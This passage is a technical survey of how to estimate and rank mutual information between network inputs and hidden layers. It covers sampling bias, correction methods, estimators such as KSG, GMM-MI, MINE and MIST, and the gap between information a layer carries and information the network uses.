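Suppose we have 2,000 cases and a layer with 50 states after binning. Bias adds 9 × 49/4,000 = 0.110 nats, or 0.16 bits, to the score of an irrelevant input with ten values. It adds 49/4,000 = 0.012 nats, or 0.02 bits, to the score of an irrelevant binary input. A binary input with 0.1 bits of real information would therefore score about 0.12 bits and rank below the irrelevant ten-valued input.

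This would happen in most samples. *Ranking by Dependence* (Steck, 2012) gives the standard deviation of the estimate for independent variables as √(d/2)/N nats, where d = (K_X − 1)(K_H − 1). For the ten-valued input, this is only 0.011 bits. The bias formula also gives a slightly low value here, because 2,000 cases provide an average of only four for each of the 500 combinations of input value and layer state. If all combinations are equally likely, the average excess is closer to 0.17 bits.

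Real rankings mix inputs of this kind. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) studied TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. For one hidden unit, the three inputs with the highest mutual information were the number of intensive care admissions in the past year, heart rate, and whether the patient had hypothyroidism. They calculated these scores only for patients with a particular group of diagnoses, which reduces the sample. Plug-in estimates would inflate the score for heart rate more than the score for a yes/no diagnosis. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that their significance tests for the link between units and diagnoses don't account for scarce data.

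Comparisons between layers have the same problem. A wide layer can appear to carry more information about an input than a narrow one simply because it has more possible states. Similarly, Ince and colleagues warn that the exact timing of a neuron's spikes has many more possible patterns than the spike count has possible values, so an uncorrected analysis can make timing look important when it isn't.

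### When every case has its own state

If a layer has so many states that no two cases share one, each observed state identifies a single case and therefore its value of X_i. The estimated S(X_i|H) is then zero, so the score equals the observed entropy of X_i. An input with ten equally common values scores 3.32 bits and an evenly split yes/no input scores 1 bit, even if the layer carries no information about either. Panzeri and Treves describe the same effect for unbinned continuous responses.

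A layer doesn't have to be very wide for nearly every case to have a unique pattern. If 20 on/off units switched independently and were each on half the time, more than 99% of 2,000 cases would have a unique pattern.

An injective layer also gives every input a score equal to its full entropy, but that score is correct because the layer determines the input. With too few samples, an input that the layer ignores can get the same score even if it is unrelated to all the other inputs.

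Alongside their study of binary networks, Nothnagel and Geiger tested entropy estimates on 1,000 samples of vectors of independent on/off variables, whose true entropy they could calculate. The estimates began to diverge from the true entropy at about eight dimensions. They levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which is the maximum possible with 1,000 samples, even though the true entropy of 20 fair coin flips, for example, is 20 bits.

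Nothnagel and Geiger's estimates were too low, whereas scores for single inputs tend to be too high. They estimated I(X;H), which equals S(H) in a deterministic network. A single-input score also subtracts S(H|X_i), which is underestimated even more than S(H) because each input value has only some of the samples. For example, suppose the layer consists of 20 fair coin flips and a binary input is unrelated to them. Both entropies are 20 bits, so the correct score is 0. With 1,000 samples, 500 for each input value, the estimate of S(H) is about log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits and the estimate of S(H|X_i) is about log₂ 500 = 8.97 bits, which gives a score of 1 bit.

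Nothnagel and Geiger conclude from theoretical results on the plug-in estimate that about 800 samples are enough for a layer of up to seven binary units, and 10,000 for up to ten. By this standard, some earlier studies used far too few samples for the size of their layers. One estimated the entropy of layers with 20 binary units, which have about a million possible states, from 60,000 images.

They raise the same objection to the quantised networks of Lorenzen and colleagues, in which a layer of eight units has about 10¹⁹ possible states. The criticism is fair for the results on handwritten digits, but it doesn't apply to the task with 12 binary inputs, because Lorenzen and colleagues counted all 4,096 possible input patterns. A layer that uses only a few of its possible states needs fewer samples, but researchers don't usually know in advance how many states a layer will use.

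### Correcting for the number of states

The Miller–Madow correction adds (K − 1)/(2N) nats to each estimated entropy, where K is the number of states that occur in the sample and N is the number of samples. For mutual information, this is equivalent to subtracting the bias given by Panzeri and Treves's general formula, but counting only the combinations of states that occur in the sample instead of all possible ones.

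The correction depends on the number of possible combinations, which is hard to know. Counting only the observed ones makes the correction too small, while assuming that every combination can occur may make it too large. Panzeri and Treves estimate the number with a Bayesian method. In a simulation with 16 stimuli and 16 response bins, their corrected estimate was as accurate with about 16 trials per stimulus as the uncorrected estimate was with 256.

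The Miller–Madow correction does not reduce the bias when every case has its own layer state. A sample of 2,000 cases then contains 2,000 layer states and 2,000 combinations of layer state and input value. For an irrelevant input with ten values, the score is already 3.32 bits too high, and the correction adds another 0.003 bits.

Paninski (2003) warns that bias can remain even in "bias-corrected" estimates, and that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error. More data doesn't necessarily reduce the bias if researchers use it to make the bins finer. If K_H doubles whenever N doubles, the first-order bias stays about the same.

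The appendix to *Internal Planning in Language Models* prints the bias as negative and adds the correction, which would double the error for independent variables. Anyone copying the formula should therefore check its sign. The wrong sign probably made little difference to the study itself, since its samples were very large and a different estimator gave nearly the same values.

### Extrapolating to unlimited data

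Another approach is to measure how the score changes with the sample size. Ince and colleagues describe a version that assumes the estimate equals I + a/N + b/N², where I is the true value and a and b are unknown constants:

1. Calculate the score from all N cases and call it I_1.
2. Split the data into halves, calculate the score for each, and call the average I_2.
3. Do the same with quarters to get I_4.
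4. Solve the three equations for I, which gives (8I_1 − 6I_2 + I_4)/3.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, use a simpler straight-line fit. They note that direct counting works only for about ten neurons, so for larger populations they assume neurons respond independently once the stimulus is fixed. They then need to estimate only each neuron's firing probability for each stimulus. The assumption would be risky for a hidden layer, because units that share other inputs can vary together even when X_i is fixed. It also failed to capture the strong correlations between neurons in one dataset that Li and colleagues analysed, which came from earlier recordings of a salamander retina.

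Extrapolation can fail without warning. If every case has its own hidden-layer state in the full data, the same is true in the halves and quarters. For an input with ten equally common values, all three scores are then about 3.32 bits, and so is the extrapolated value, so the estimate appears to have converged.

Just before this point, the fitted curve may have the wrong shape, because the term a/N grows without limit as the sample shrinks but the estimate cannot exceed the entropy of the input. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* therefore uses a bounded curve, which gave more accurate results.

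### Subtracting a shuffled score

The third remedy is to randomly shuffle the recorded values of X_i among the cases, leave the activations unchanged, and recalculate the score. Any information that remains is due to chance. (Panizza and Cerione's shuffling test differed because they ran the shuffled data through the network again.) *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* repeats the shuffle 100 times for each brain cell. It subtracts the average shuffled score as an estimate of the bias and uses the highest as the significance threshold.

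Panzeri and Treves explain that subtracting the average shuffled score is reliable only if every combination of stimulus and response is possible. Otherwise, shuffling creates combinations that cannot occur in the real data and overestimates the bias. Suppose each of the ten input values leads to its own five of the 50 layer states. The true score is 3.32 bits and the plug-in estimate is almost exactly right, but the average shuffled score is about 0.16 bits, so subtracting it lowers the estimate to 3.16 bits. This is a particular concern in hidden layers because an input with a strong effect is likely to rule out many states.

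When every case has its own state, each shuffle gives the same score as the real data. The corrected score is then zero for every input, including the relevant ones.

In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) compared extrapolation with shuffling in simulations of pairs of neurons. Extrapolation tended to leave the joint information slightly too high, while shuffling left it slightly too low, because shuffled data contain no real information and the bias is largest in that case. A weighted average of the two corrections worked best. They also found that synergy is much more biased than redundancy. In some simulations, the uncorrected estimates showed more synergy than redundancy when the opposite was true. The same problem is likely when a layer's information is split into these parts.

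A different shuffling procedure removes the correlations between neurons instead of the link with the stimulus. In *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) recommend combining this procedure with one of the general corrections. They report unbiased estimates with as few trials per stimulus as there are possible responses. Ince and colleagues say that the procedure works well for weakly correlated neurons, but hidden units may not be weakly correlated.

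The number of samples needed depends heavily on the correction. For an input with ten values and a layer with 50 states, the ratio in Ince and colleagues' simulation implies about 16,000 samples without any correction. Lorenz and colleagues' rule, that the number of samples should be more than four times the number of combinations, implies more than 2,000. Panzeri and Treves's correction may need only about 500. These figures are only rough guides because they come from different simulations with different tolerances for error.

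### What a shuffled baseline can establish

A shuffled baseline can show that an input and a layer are dependent. If they were independent, the real score would be higher than all of 100 shuffled scores only about 1% of the time. This assumes that the cases are independent of one another. Hourly weather readings depend on earlier readings, and shuffling them individually destroys this pattern, which can make the threshold too low. Testing many inputs also produces false positives, about two on average if forty irrelevant inputs are tested at the 5% level.

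Comparing inputs with different numbers of values is harder. The table continues the example with 2,000 cases and 50 layer states. It shows average scores calculated from the formulas above, assuming every combination is possible. The fourth column divides the corrected score by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. The last column is Steck's "standardized information", √(2NÎ) − √d, where Î is the plug-in estimate in nats.

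| Input and true score | Plug-in (bits) | Minus shuffled average (bits) | Divided by shuffled spread | Steck's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values, 0 bits | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two values, 0 bits | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two values, 0.1 bits | 0.12 | 0.1 | 28 | 11.1 |
| Ten values, 0.2 bits | 0.36 | 0.2 | 19 | 10.6 |

Subtracting the shuffled average ranks the inputs correctly here, but only on average. The scores of irrelevant ten-valued inputs vary three times as much as those of binary ones. Out of 20 irrelevant inputs of each type, the highest corrected score would typically be about 0.02 bits for the ten-valued inputs and 0.007 bits for the binary ones. Irrelevant inputs with many values therefore still tend to rank above those with few.

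Steck found a similar effect when selecting the best predictor of a four-class target from ten binary and ten four-valued variables. In one version of the test, the binary variables carried more information, but with small samples, selecting by the bias-corrected score still tended to pick a four-valued variable.

Dividing by the spread solves this problem for irrelevant inputs but creates another for relevant ones. In the table, the divided score ranks the binary input above an input with twice as much information, because it measures how surprising a score would be under independence rather than how large the true value is. Steck's score is meant as a compromise. It gives the right order with 20,000 samples but not with 2,000.

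Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance*, conclude that making a ranking fair is difficult in general. They show that standardised scores are fair when the true dependence is zero, but otherwise favour variables with more samples or fewer categories. They suggest subtracting a high percentile of the chance scores instead of their average, and checking how the ranking changes with the percentile.

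Missing values cause the same problem because they give each input a different sample size. Romano and colleagues compared squared correlations, a simpler measure of dependence, in samples of 20 to 100 cases where the true correlation was zero. The smallest sample was the most likely to have the highest value, even after they subtracted the average expected by chance. In data on 201 countries, foreign aid given ranked highest on this score as the variable most closely related to deaths from breast cancer, while the number of new breast cancer cases ranked highest on the standardised score.

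Researchers can avoid differences in sample size by using only cases in which every input is present, though this may leave few cases. They can also merge values so that every input has the same number of values, all equally common. But a yes/no input has only two values, and reducing temperature to "hot" and "cold" to match it would discard most of the information that the layer might carry about temperature.

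## Estimators that do not use bins

Several estimators work with the original numbers and do not require reducing temperature to "hot" and "cold". Each replaces the bin width with some other setting and has its own failure modes. Most of the tests below use synthetic data or compare hidden units with physical quantities, and none checks a ranking by I(X_i;H) against known scores.

### Kernel density estimates

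A kernel density estimate places a smooth bump, usually a normal curve, on every data point and adds the bumps up. Doing this for an input X_i, a hidden unit H_j and the pair gives three estimated densities. The score is the average over all cases of

log [p̂(x_i,h_j) / (p̂(x_i) p̂(h_j))]

The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, acts like the width of a bin. If the bumps are very wide, the ratio is close to 1 everywhere and every input scores zero. If they are very narrow, only a case's own bump contributes to the density at that case. The ratio is then N, the number of cases, and every input scores log N, whether or not it has any connection with the unit. (Some versions avoid this by leaving out each case's own bump.)

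One bandwidth may not suit every input. Two normal variables with a correlation of 0.99 have 2.83 bits of mutual information. Even with unlimited data, a bandwidth of 0.3 standard deviations gives an estimate of only 1.82 bits, while 0.1 gives 2.69. But with few cases, a narrow bandwidth inflates the scores of weakly related inputs, because the estimated density follows chance clumps of points.

### Counting neighbours

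Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, let the distance between data points set the scale. Their estimator, known as KSG, works as follows:

1. For each case, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour. The distance between two cases is either the difference between their inputs or the difference between their activations, whichever is larger.
2. Count the other cases whose input alone is closer than this distance, and call the number n_X.
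3. Count the other cases whose activations alone are closer than this distance, and call the number n_H.
4. Calculate

I(X_i;H) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_X + 1) + ψ(n_H + 1)⟩

The angle brackets mean an average over all cases. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the result is in nats.

If we replace ψ with the logarithm, each case contributes roughly log[kN/(n_X n_H)]. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, k is 4, and 100 cases are close on the input and 40 on the activations. If the input and activations were independent, we would expect 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 4 cases to be close on both. That equals k, so the case contributes about zero. If only 20 cases were close on each, we would expect 0.4 to be close on both. Since k is ten times that, the case would contribute log 10, or 3.3 bits.

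KSG uses the same distance to estimate all three entropies, so their errors largely cancel. They would not cancel if each entropy were estimated separately from its own kth neighbour, because the error of each estimate depends on the distance to that neighbour, which is greater when the neighbour has to be close on both variables.

In every test that Kraskov and colleagues ran on independent variables, the average estimate was zero to within statistical error. They conjecture that this is always true but have no proof. This is a considerable advantage for ranking inputs, because the plug-in estimate gives irrelevant inputs higher scores when they take many values.

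Nearest-neighbour estimators require a choice of k, the number of neighbours. *Evaluation of mutual information estimators on nonlinear dynamic systems* (2008) likens a large k to a small number of bins, though the correspondence is not exact because the neighbourhoods vary in size. A small k reduces bias but increases variance. Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, offer a criterion for choosing k and a way to check for bias. They also note that no estimator can be good for every distribution.

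KSG has several weaknesses that matter for hidden layers:

- **Repeated values.** If a pair of values occurs more than k times, the distance to the kth neighbour is zero, as if the variables matched in infinitely fine detail. With 200 cases and k = 3, each such case contributes 10.6 bits, even if the variables are unrelated. This can easily happen with a yes/no input and a ReLU unit that often outputs 0. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) suggests adding noise or transforming the variables.
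- **Units of measurement.** Suppose a hidden unit copies an input, but the data file records the input in kilometres while the unit works in metres. The recorded inputs may then be so close together that nearly every case counts as a neighbour, and the score can drop almost to zero. Rescaling all the variables to the same spread avoids this.
- **A ceiling.** If a unit copies a continuous input exactly, the true value is infinite, but KSG gives ψ(N) − ψ(k). For k = 3, this is 8.6 bits with 1,000 cases and 12.0 bits with 10,000. Without repeated values, no input can score higher.
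- **Wide layers.** With many units, even the nearest neighbour is far away, so KSG can't pick up fine structure.

### Gaussian mixtures

*A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (Piras, Peiris and colleagues, 2023) describes the joint density as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of normal distributions. The method, GMM-MI, adds components one at a time until another no longer improves the fit to held-out data. It then draws bootstrap samples (each the same size as the data and drawn from it with replacement) and fits a mixture to each. The mutual information values of these mixtures give an average and an error bar. The number of components replaces the bandwidth, but the user doesn't have to choose it.

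The researchers first tested GMM-MI on 200 samples from three families of two-variable distributions with known mutual information. KSG was the fastest and usually came close to the true value, but it was biased in some cases, such as at correlations of about 0.4. The neural estimator MINE, described below, was more variable. GMM-MI agreed well with the true values. In 500 repetitions at each of three sample sizes, from 200 to 20,000, its average error was well below its typical error bar.

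Holmes and Nemenman had warned against using the bootstrap with KSG, and Piras and colleagues also repeated their experiment. They drew 200 samples from two normal variables with a correlation of 0.6, which share 0.32 bits, and resampled them 20 times. With k = 3, KSG's average was wrong by a factor of four, while GMM-MI and MINE were accurate. KSG fails because a bootstrap sample contains many cases more than once. These copies don't distort GMM-MI's estimate because a mixture of a few broad normal distributions can't closely follow individual points. Error bars for a KSG ranking should therefore not come from an ordinary bootstrap.

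Piras and colleagues also re-estimated two sets of earlier results. Both sets come from networks whose hidden units include random noise, so the true mutual information is finite. Both compare hidden units with physical quantities rather than with the network's inputs.

In the first, Lucie-Smith and colleagues had trained a network to summarise simulated dark matter haloes, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form, in three hidden units. They used kernel density estimates to measure the mutual information between each unit and the halo's density at 13 distances from its centre, and reported results for bandwidths of 0.1 and 0.3. For the same 4,332 haloes, GMM-MI agreed with the 0.1 results where the mutual information was high and with the 0.3 results where it was low. The kernel density estimates were therefore probably too high for weak dependences at a bandwidth of 0.1 and too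 low for strong ones at 0.3.

In the second, Sedaghat and colleagues had used 40-bin histograms to compare hidden units with properties such as a star's temperature, in a network trained on about 7,000 spectra. GMM-MI found the same strongest links, but the histograms gave higher scores to some of the weak ones, such as those with the star's metallicity (its share of elements heavier than helium), probably because they had too many bins. For two unrelated variables with 40 bins each and 7,000 cases, the usual formula for plug-in bias gives about 0.16 bits, roughly ten times GMM-MI's typical error bar.

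The true values in these two cases are unknown, so the comparison can't prove that GMM-MI's estimates are correct. But GMM-MI behaved well on the synthetic data, and one would expect this pattern from a narrow bandwidth or too many bins.

GMM-MI is most convincing for one input and one unit. Scoring an input against a layer of 64 units would require more than 2,000 parameters for each component of the mixture. The method can also give a finite score when the true mutual information is infinite, as it is when a unit exactly copies a standard normal input. GMM-MI adds a small constant to each variance to keep the fit stable, and in this case the score depends on that constant. A constant of 10⁻¹² gives about 19 bits.

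### Neural lower bounds

MINE (mutual information neural estimation), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, can handle a whole layer at once. It trains a second network, T, to give high values to real pairs of input and activations and low values to shuffled pairs. Training maximises

E_real[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

where the two averages are over real and shuffled pairs. With exact averages, the result can never exceed the mutual information, and a good enough T can bring it as close as one likes. The user has to choose the size of T and how to train it.

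In practice, both averages are estimated from samples, and the second is hard to estimate because a few rare pairs can dominate it. Suppose that in samples of 1,000 pairs each, T is 20 for every real pair and 0 for every shuffled pair, so the formula gives 20 nats. If T is also 20 for one in every 1,000 possible shuffled pairs, the exact value is only 6.9 nats. A sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs would contain no such pair 37% of the time, so the user can't rule this out.

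McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that every method has a similar limit. Consider any procedure that, whatever the distribution, gives a value no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. With N cases, where N is at least 50, its result will be at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time, however large the true value is. The limit is 27 bits for 1,000 cases and 47 bits for a million. A guaranteed lower bound of 100 bits would take about 90 trillion cases.

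The limit exists because some values are too rare to appear twice in a sample. If we draw N values from a list of many times N² equally likely ones, we will probably see no repeats, so we can't tell whether the list is finite or infinite. A procedure that must be valid for every distribution has to allow for the possibility that the list is finite. The entropy is then only a little more than 2 ln N, and mutual information can't exceed entropy.

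This limit doesn't matter for many discrete inputs, because their entropy is well below it. It matters for I(X;H) when X is an image, and for continuous inputs that a noisy layer encodes very precisely. If two such inputs have true scores of 30 and 60 bits, no method can guarantee more than about 27 bits for either from 1,000 cases, so guaranteed bounds couldn't tell them apart.

The theorem limits what a method can guarantee, but an estimate without a guarantee may still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies with neural networks and subtracting one from the other. The resulting estimate can be large, but it may be too high or too low. They also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

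### Which estimator suits which data

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, July 2026) compared these methods on data with known mutual information. It also tested MINDE, which trains a diffusion model (a network that learns to remove noise from data) with and without access to the other variable, and estimates mutual information from the difference between the two. The paper found "no universal winner".

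| Data | Worked well | Worked badly |
|---|---|---|
| One to three dimensions per variable | KSG, which was also cheap | MINE and similar methods, especially at high values |
| As few as 500 samples, low mutual information | KSG and MINE | MINDE, which tended to overestimate |
| Image summaries of 16 numbers | KSG (errors up to 0.01 nats) and MINE (up to 0.02) | One version of MINDE (errors of 4 nats or more) |
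| Image summaries of 512 numbers | MINE (errors up to 0.05 nats) | KSG ran out of time, and MINDE was numerically unstable |
| Many dimensions, high mutual information | MINDE | MINE and similar methods |

KSG was most accurate with k = 1. Across tests on normal variables with true mutual information of up to 10 nats, its average error rose from 1.80 nats at k = 1 to 2.85 nats at k = 20.

The first row covers a single input and a single hidden unit, so KSG or GMM-MI is a sensible choice for I(X_i;H_j). For a whole layer, Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data first, even for neural estimators. MINE was nearly perfect on the short image summaries but did poorly on raw images.

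But compression can change a ranking. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) prove in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* that even the linear compression that best reconstructs the data can destroy any amount of mutual information. For example, suppose one unit copies X_1 with a large amplitude and another copies X_2 with a small one. If we keep only the direction in which the activations vary most, X_2 will score zero.

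High scores are also difficult to estimate because they are more sensitive to small errors. For two normal variables, an error of 0.001 in the estimated correlation changes the mutual information by 0.001 bits if the correlation is 0.5, but by 0.07 bits if it is 0.99. Good results on a benchmark may also require more data than a typical study has. *MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes another diffusion method that succeeded on 39 of 40 standard tasks, but it trained on 100,000 samples for each. By comparison, Panizza and Cerione had brain samples from 559 people.

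### Learning to estimate from known answers

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict mutual information directly from a dataset's samples. They trained it on 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, each with between 10 and 500 samples and up to 32 dimensions.

| Average squared error, 300 to 500 samples | KSG | MINE | MIST |
|---|---|---|---|
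| Families of distributions seen in training | 27 | 120,000 | 0.28 |
| New families | 43 | 33,000 | 8.8 |

MIST was clearly the most accurate, but its error was about 30 times as large on new families. More samples didn't reduce the error on those families, which was 8.0 with fewer than 100 samples. The new families came from the same software as the training data, so real activations could be even further from the training data. MIST also can't predict values outside its training range. Gritsai and colleagues mention discrete distributions, which would include yes/no inputs, as a possible problem. They provide a measure of how far a dataset is from the training data, which had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the error.

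Gritsai and colleagues ran a test similar to ranking inputs by their mutual information with a hidden layer, but with the target Y in place of the layer. Only two of 32 normally distributed inputs affected Y, and each method scored the inputs by I(X_i;Y). MIST separated the two relevant inputs from the others better than KSG and MINE did, especially with few samples. For applications that only need the right order, they suggest training future versions of MIST to rank datasets correctly instead of predicting exact values.

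### A kernel measure in place of mutual information

Some researchers avoid estimating mutual information. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, look for the tokens in a language model's reasoning whose hidden vectors are most closely related to the correct answer. They call their measure mutual information but calculate the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

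HSIC compares every pair of cases. The similarity of two values u and v is exp(−‖u − v‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. HSIC is high if the pairs that are similar on one variable also tend to be similar on the other. More exactly, it subtracts the average similarities for each variable, multiplies the two results for each pair and averages the products over all pairs.

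With this kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent, so it is a reasonable test for dependence. But its values aren't in bits, because it measures similarity rather than a reduction in uncertainty. If a unit copies a fair coin flip, coded as 0 or 1, the mutual information is 1 bit, while HSIC is 0.19 with σ = 0.5, 0.04 with σ = 1 and 0.000006 with σ = 10.

HSIC can also rank inputs in the opposite order from mutual information. Suppose one unit copies a coin flip, another copies an input with 16 equally likely values, and σ is so small that different values count as completely dissimilar. HSIC is then 0.25 for the coin flip and 0.06 for the other input, while mutual information is 1 bit and 4 bits, respectively.

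The bandwidth σ has to match the scale of the activations, because otherwise all pairs look either alike or completely different. Yauw and colleagues set σ to 50 for two Qwen models and to the median distance between hidden vectors for a Llama model. They then looked for "peaks", tokens with unusually high HSIC. In the smaller Qwen model, the share of logic problems with at least one peak was 41.5% at σ = 10, zero at 25 and at the chosen value of 50, 22% at 100 and 60.5% at 200. On mathematics and code problems, the tokens that stood out were mostly punctuation and spaces at narrow bandwidths, and words such as "So" and "Let" at wide ones.

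### When a biased score keeps the right order

Inaccurate scores can still rank inputs correctly, as long as the estimate rises with the true value in the same way for every input. The order is still correct if every score is 30% too low, for instance. Similarly, a kernel density estimate with a bandwidth of 0.3 standard deviations gives scores that are too low for strongly correlated normal variables, but with enough data, a higher correlation still gets a higher score.

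The order of the inputs can change if the error also depends on the shape of each input's distribution. In one of Foresti and colleagues' tests, the true mutual information was 128 nats. MINDE's estimate was about 100 nats when the variables were normal and about 50 when they were uniform, even though the dependence between them was the same. Real inputs also differ in shape. Temperature may be roughly normal, while rainfall is zero on most days and very high on a few.

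Lower bounds alone also can't show which of two inputs ranks higher. If X_1 shares at least 2 bits with the hidden layer and X_2 shares at least 1.5, X_2 could still share 5. To show that X_1 ranks higher, we also need an upper bound for X_2. If X_2 is discrete, its entropy is an upper bound. A yes/no input has at most 1 bit of entropy, so an input that shares at least 1.2 bits must rank above every yes/no input.

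If every estimate is within 0.1 bits of the true score, any two inputs whose estimates differ by more than 0.2 bits are ranked correctly. But we rarely know the maximum error for real activations. And if a deterministic layer preserves several continuous inputs exactly, their true scores are all infinite, so any estimated ranking of them depends only on the sample, the estimator's settings and the spacing of the activations.

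## Information present in a layer and information the network uses

Even if the true scores are finite and the estimator finds them exactly, a high score shows only that the layer carries information about an input. The rest of the network may not use that information.

Suppose a network has three inputs, X_1, X_2 and X_3, which are independent fair coin flips. Its hidden layer has two units, H_1 = X_1 and H_2 = X_3, and its output is H_1 + 0·H_2. The layer has 1 bit of mutual information with X_1 and 1 bit with X_3, the maximum possible for each. X_1 completely determines the output, but flipping X_3 never changes it.

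The two inputs have the same score because I(X_i;H) depends only on the data and on the weights before the layer. Replacing everything after the layer so that the output copied X_3 and ignored X_1 would change neither score.

In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) give the same counterexample for a unit that carries information about a protected attribute, such as a person's race. Their measure multiplies a unit's information by the size of each outgoing weight, which gives H_2's connection the correct value of zero. They describe this weighting as heuristic. It uses only the weights leaving the unit itself, so it would miss a zero weight in a later layer.

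They also show that a unit can affect how much information the output carries about a feature even when the unit itself carries none. Suppose the feature M is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a "gate" unit W is independently 0 or −2 with equal probability. The output is M + W if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it copies M when the gate is 0 and is always 0 when the gate is −2. The gate carries no information about M, but fixing it at 0 raises the output's information about M from 0.311 bits to 1 bit.

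### Equally useful features can take up unequal space

Trained networks rarely have output weights of exactly zero, so we need evidence about what their layers contain. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two yes/no features from 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The other 27 inputs were noise. Each feature had its own output unit, so both had the same role once the network had computed them.

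By the end of training, the networks made no errors on either feature in new cases. The researchers then measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature. They fitted a linear regression that predicted the activations from the feature, and calculated the share of the activations' variance that the feature explained. (The R² of Spiridonov and colleagues runs in the opposite direction, from the activations to the input.)

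The easy feature explained far more of the variance in the activations than the hard one. The variance it explained kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. In a plot of the activations along their two main directions of variation, the points formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature was barely visible.

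Training order explained part of the gap. Networks that learned the hard feature first represented it more strongly, but the easy feature still explained more variance. Another part arose because a hard feature can be computed in various ways, and units can encode partial results instead of the answer. When the researchers counted the variance explained by all combinations of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in networks that had learned both together. Features present in 10% of cases also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half.

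Not all networks are biased towards easy features. Networks trained with moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the Adam optimiser ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. In one experiment, image classifiers with connections that bypass layers represented an object's shape most strongly, even though they learned colour first.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network used the features they had measured. They calculated the difference between typical activations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This could flip the network's answer about that feature in every case without changing its answers about the other feature. The hard feature took up less variance and needed a smaller change to flip.

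These experiments measured explained variance, not mutual information. Both answers can be read from the last hidden layer without error, so each feature shares exactly 1 bit with that layer, and the two would score equally on exact mutual information.

Binned and noisy scores would not always give the two features equal scores. Suppose one unit is 1 or −1 depending on the easy feature, and another is 0.2 or −0.2 depending on the hard one. The easy feature accounts for 96% of the variance. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each unit, both features still score about 1 bit. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the easy feature scores 0.91 bits and the hard one 0.11, although the next layer could compensate with a larger weight on the second unit. A noisy score can therefore show the bias that Lampinen and colleagues found.

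The hard feature is also computed from several inputs, but a ranking scores each input separately. If the layer encoded only the two answers, the easy input would score 1 bit. The four inputs that determine the hard feature would each score 0, for the same reason XOR inputs do, even though the network needs all of them. If the layer were injective instead, all 32 inputs would score 1 bit, including the 27 that are noise.

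Training may contribute little to a high score. Lampinen and colleagues mention in a footnote that a linear decoder could recover the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. By Fano's inequality, a 2% error rate leaves at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty about an evenly split yes/no feature, so the feature scored at least 0.86 bits out of a possible 1 before any training.

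### Layers keep information that the task does not need

Researchers who study language networks often train a small model, called a probe, to predict a property of a sentence from a network's activations. The probe's accuracy gives a lower limit on the mutual information between the property and the layer. Probing studies are therefore relevant to information scores, although most of them examine properties such as tense rather than single inputs.

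In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks retain information about properties of the input that are not useful for their task. They trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. The researchers compared networks trained on these data with networks trained on the same number of ordinary examples, using probes trained to distinguish past from present tense.

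The training data made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. For one type of network, the probe was 82.9% accurate after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone. Guessing would be 50% accurate. An accuracy of 82.8% implies at least 0.34 bits of information about tense. Results were similar when the probe predicted whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

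Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense in the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random vectors, accuracy was about the same whether or not the training data contained both tenses.

They also built an artificial task in which a network only had to compare the first letters of two strings of a's and b's. In half the strings, they inserted the letter c at a random later position. A probe could detect the c with accuracy well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less information about the c and did the task just as well. This suggests that layers keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

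These experiments show that the task did not require the information, but the trained networks' answers may still have depended on it. For example, a network trained only on past-tense sentences might respond differently to present-tense ones, even though the task does not require information about tense.

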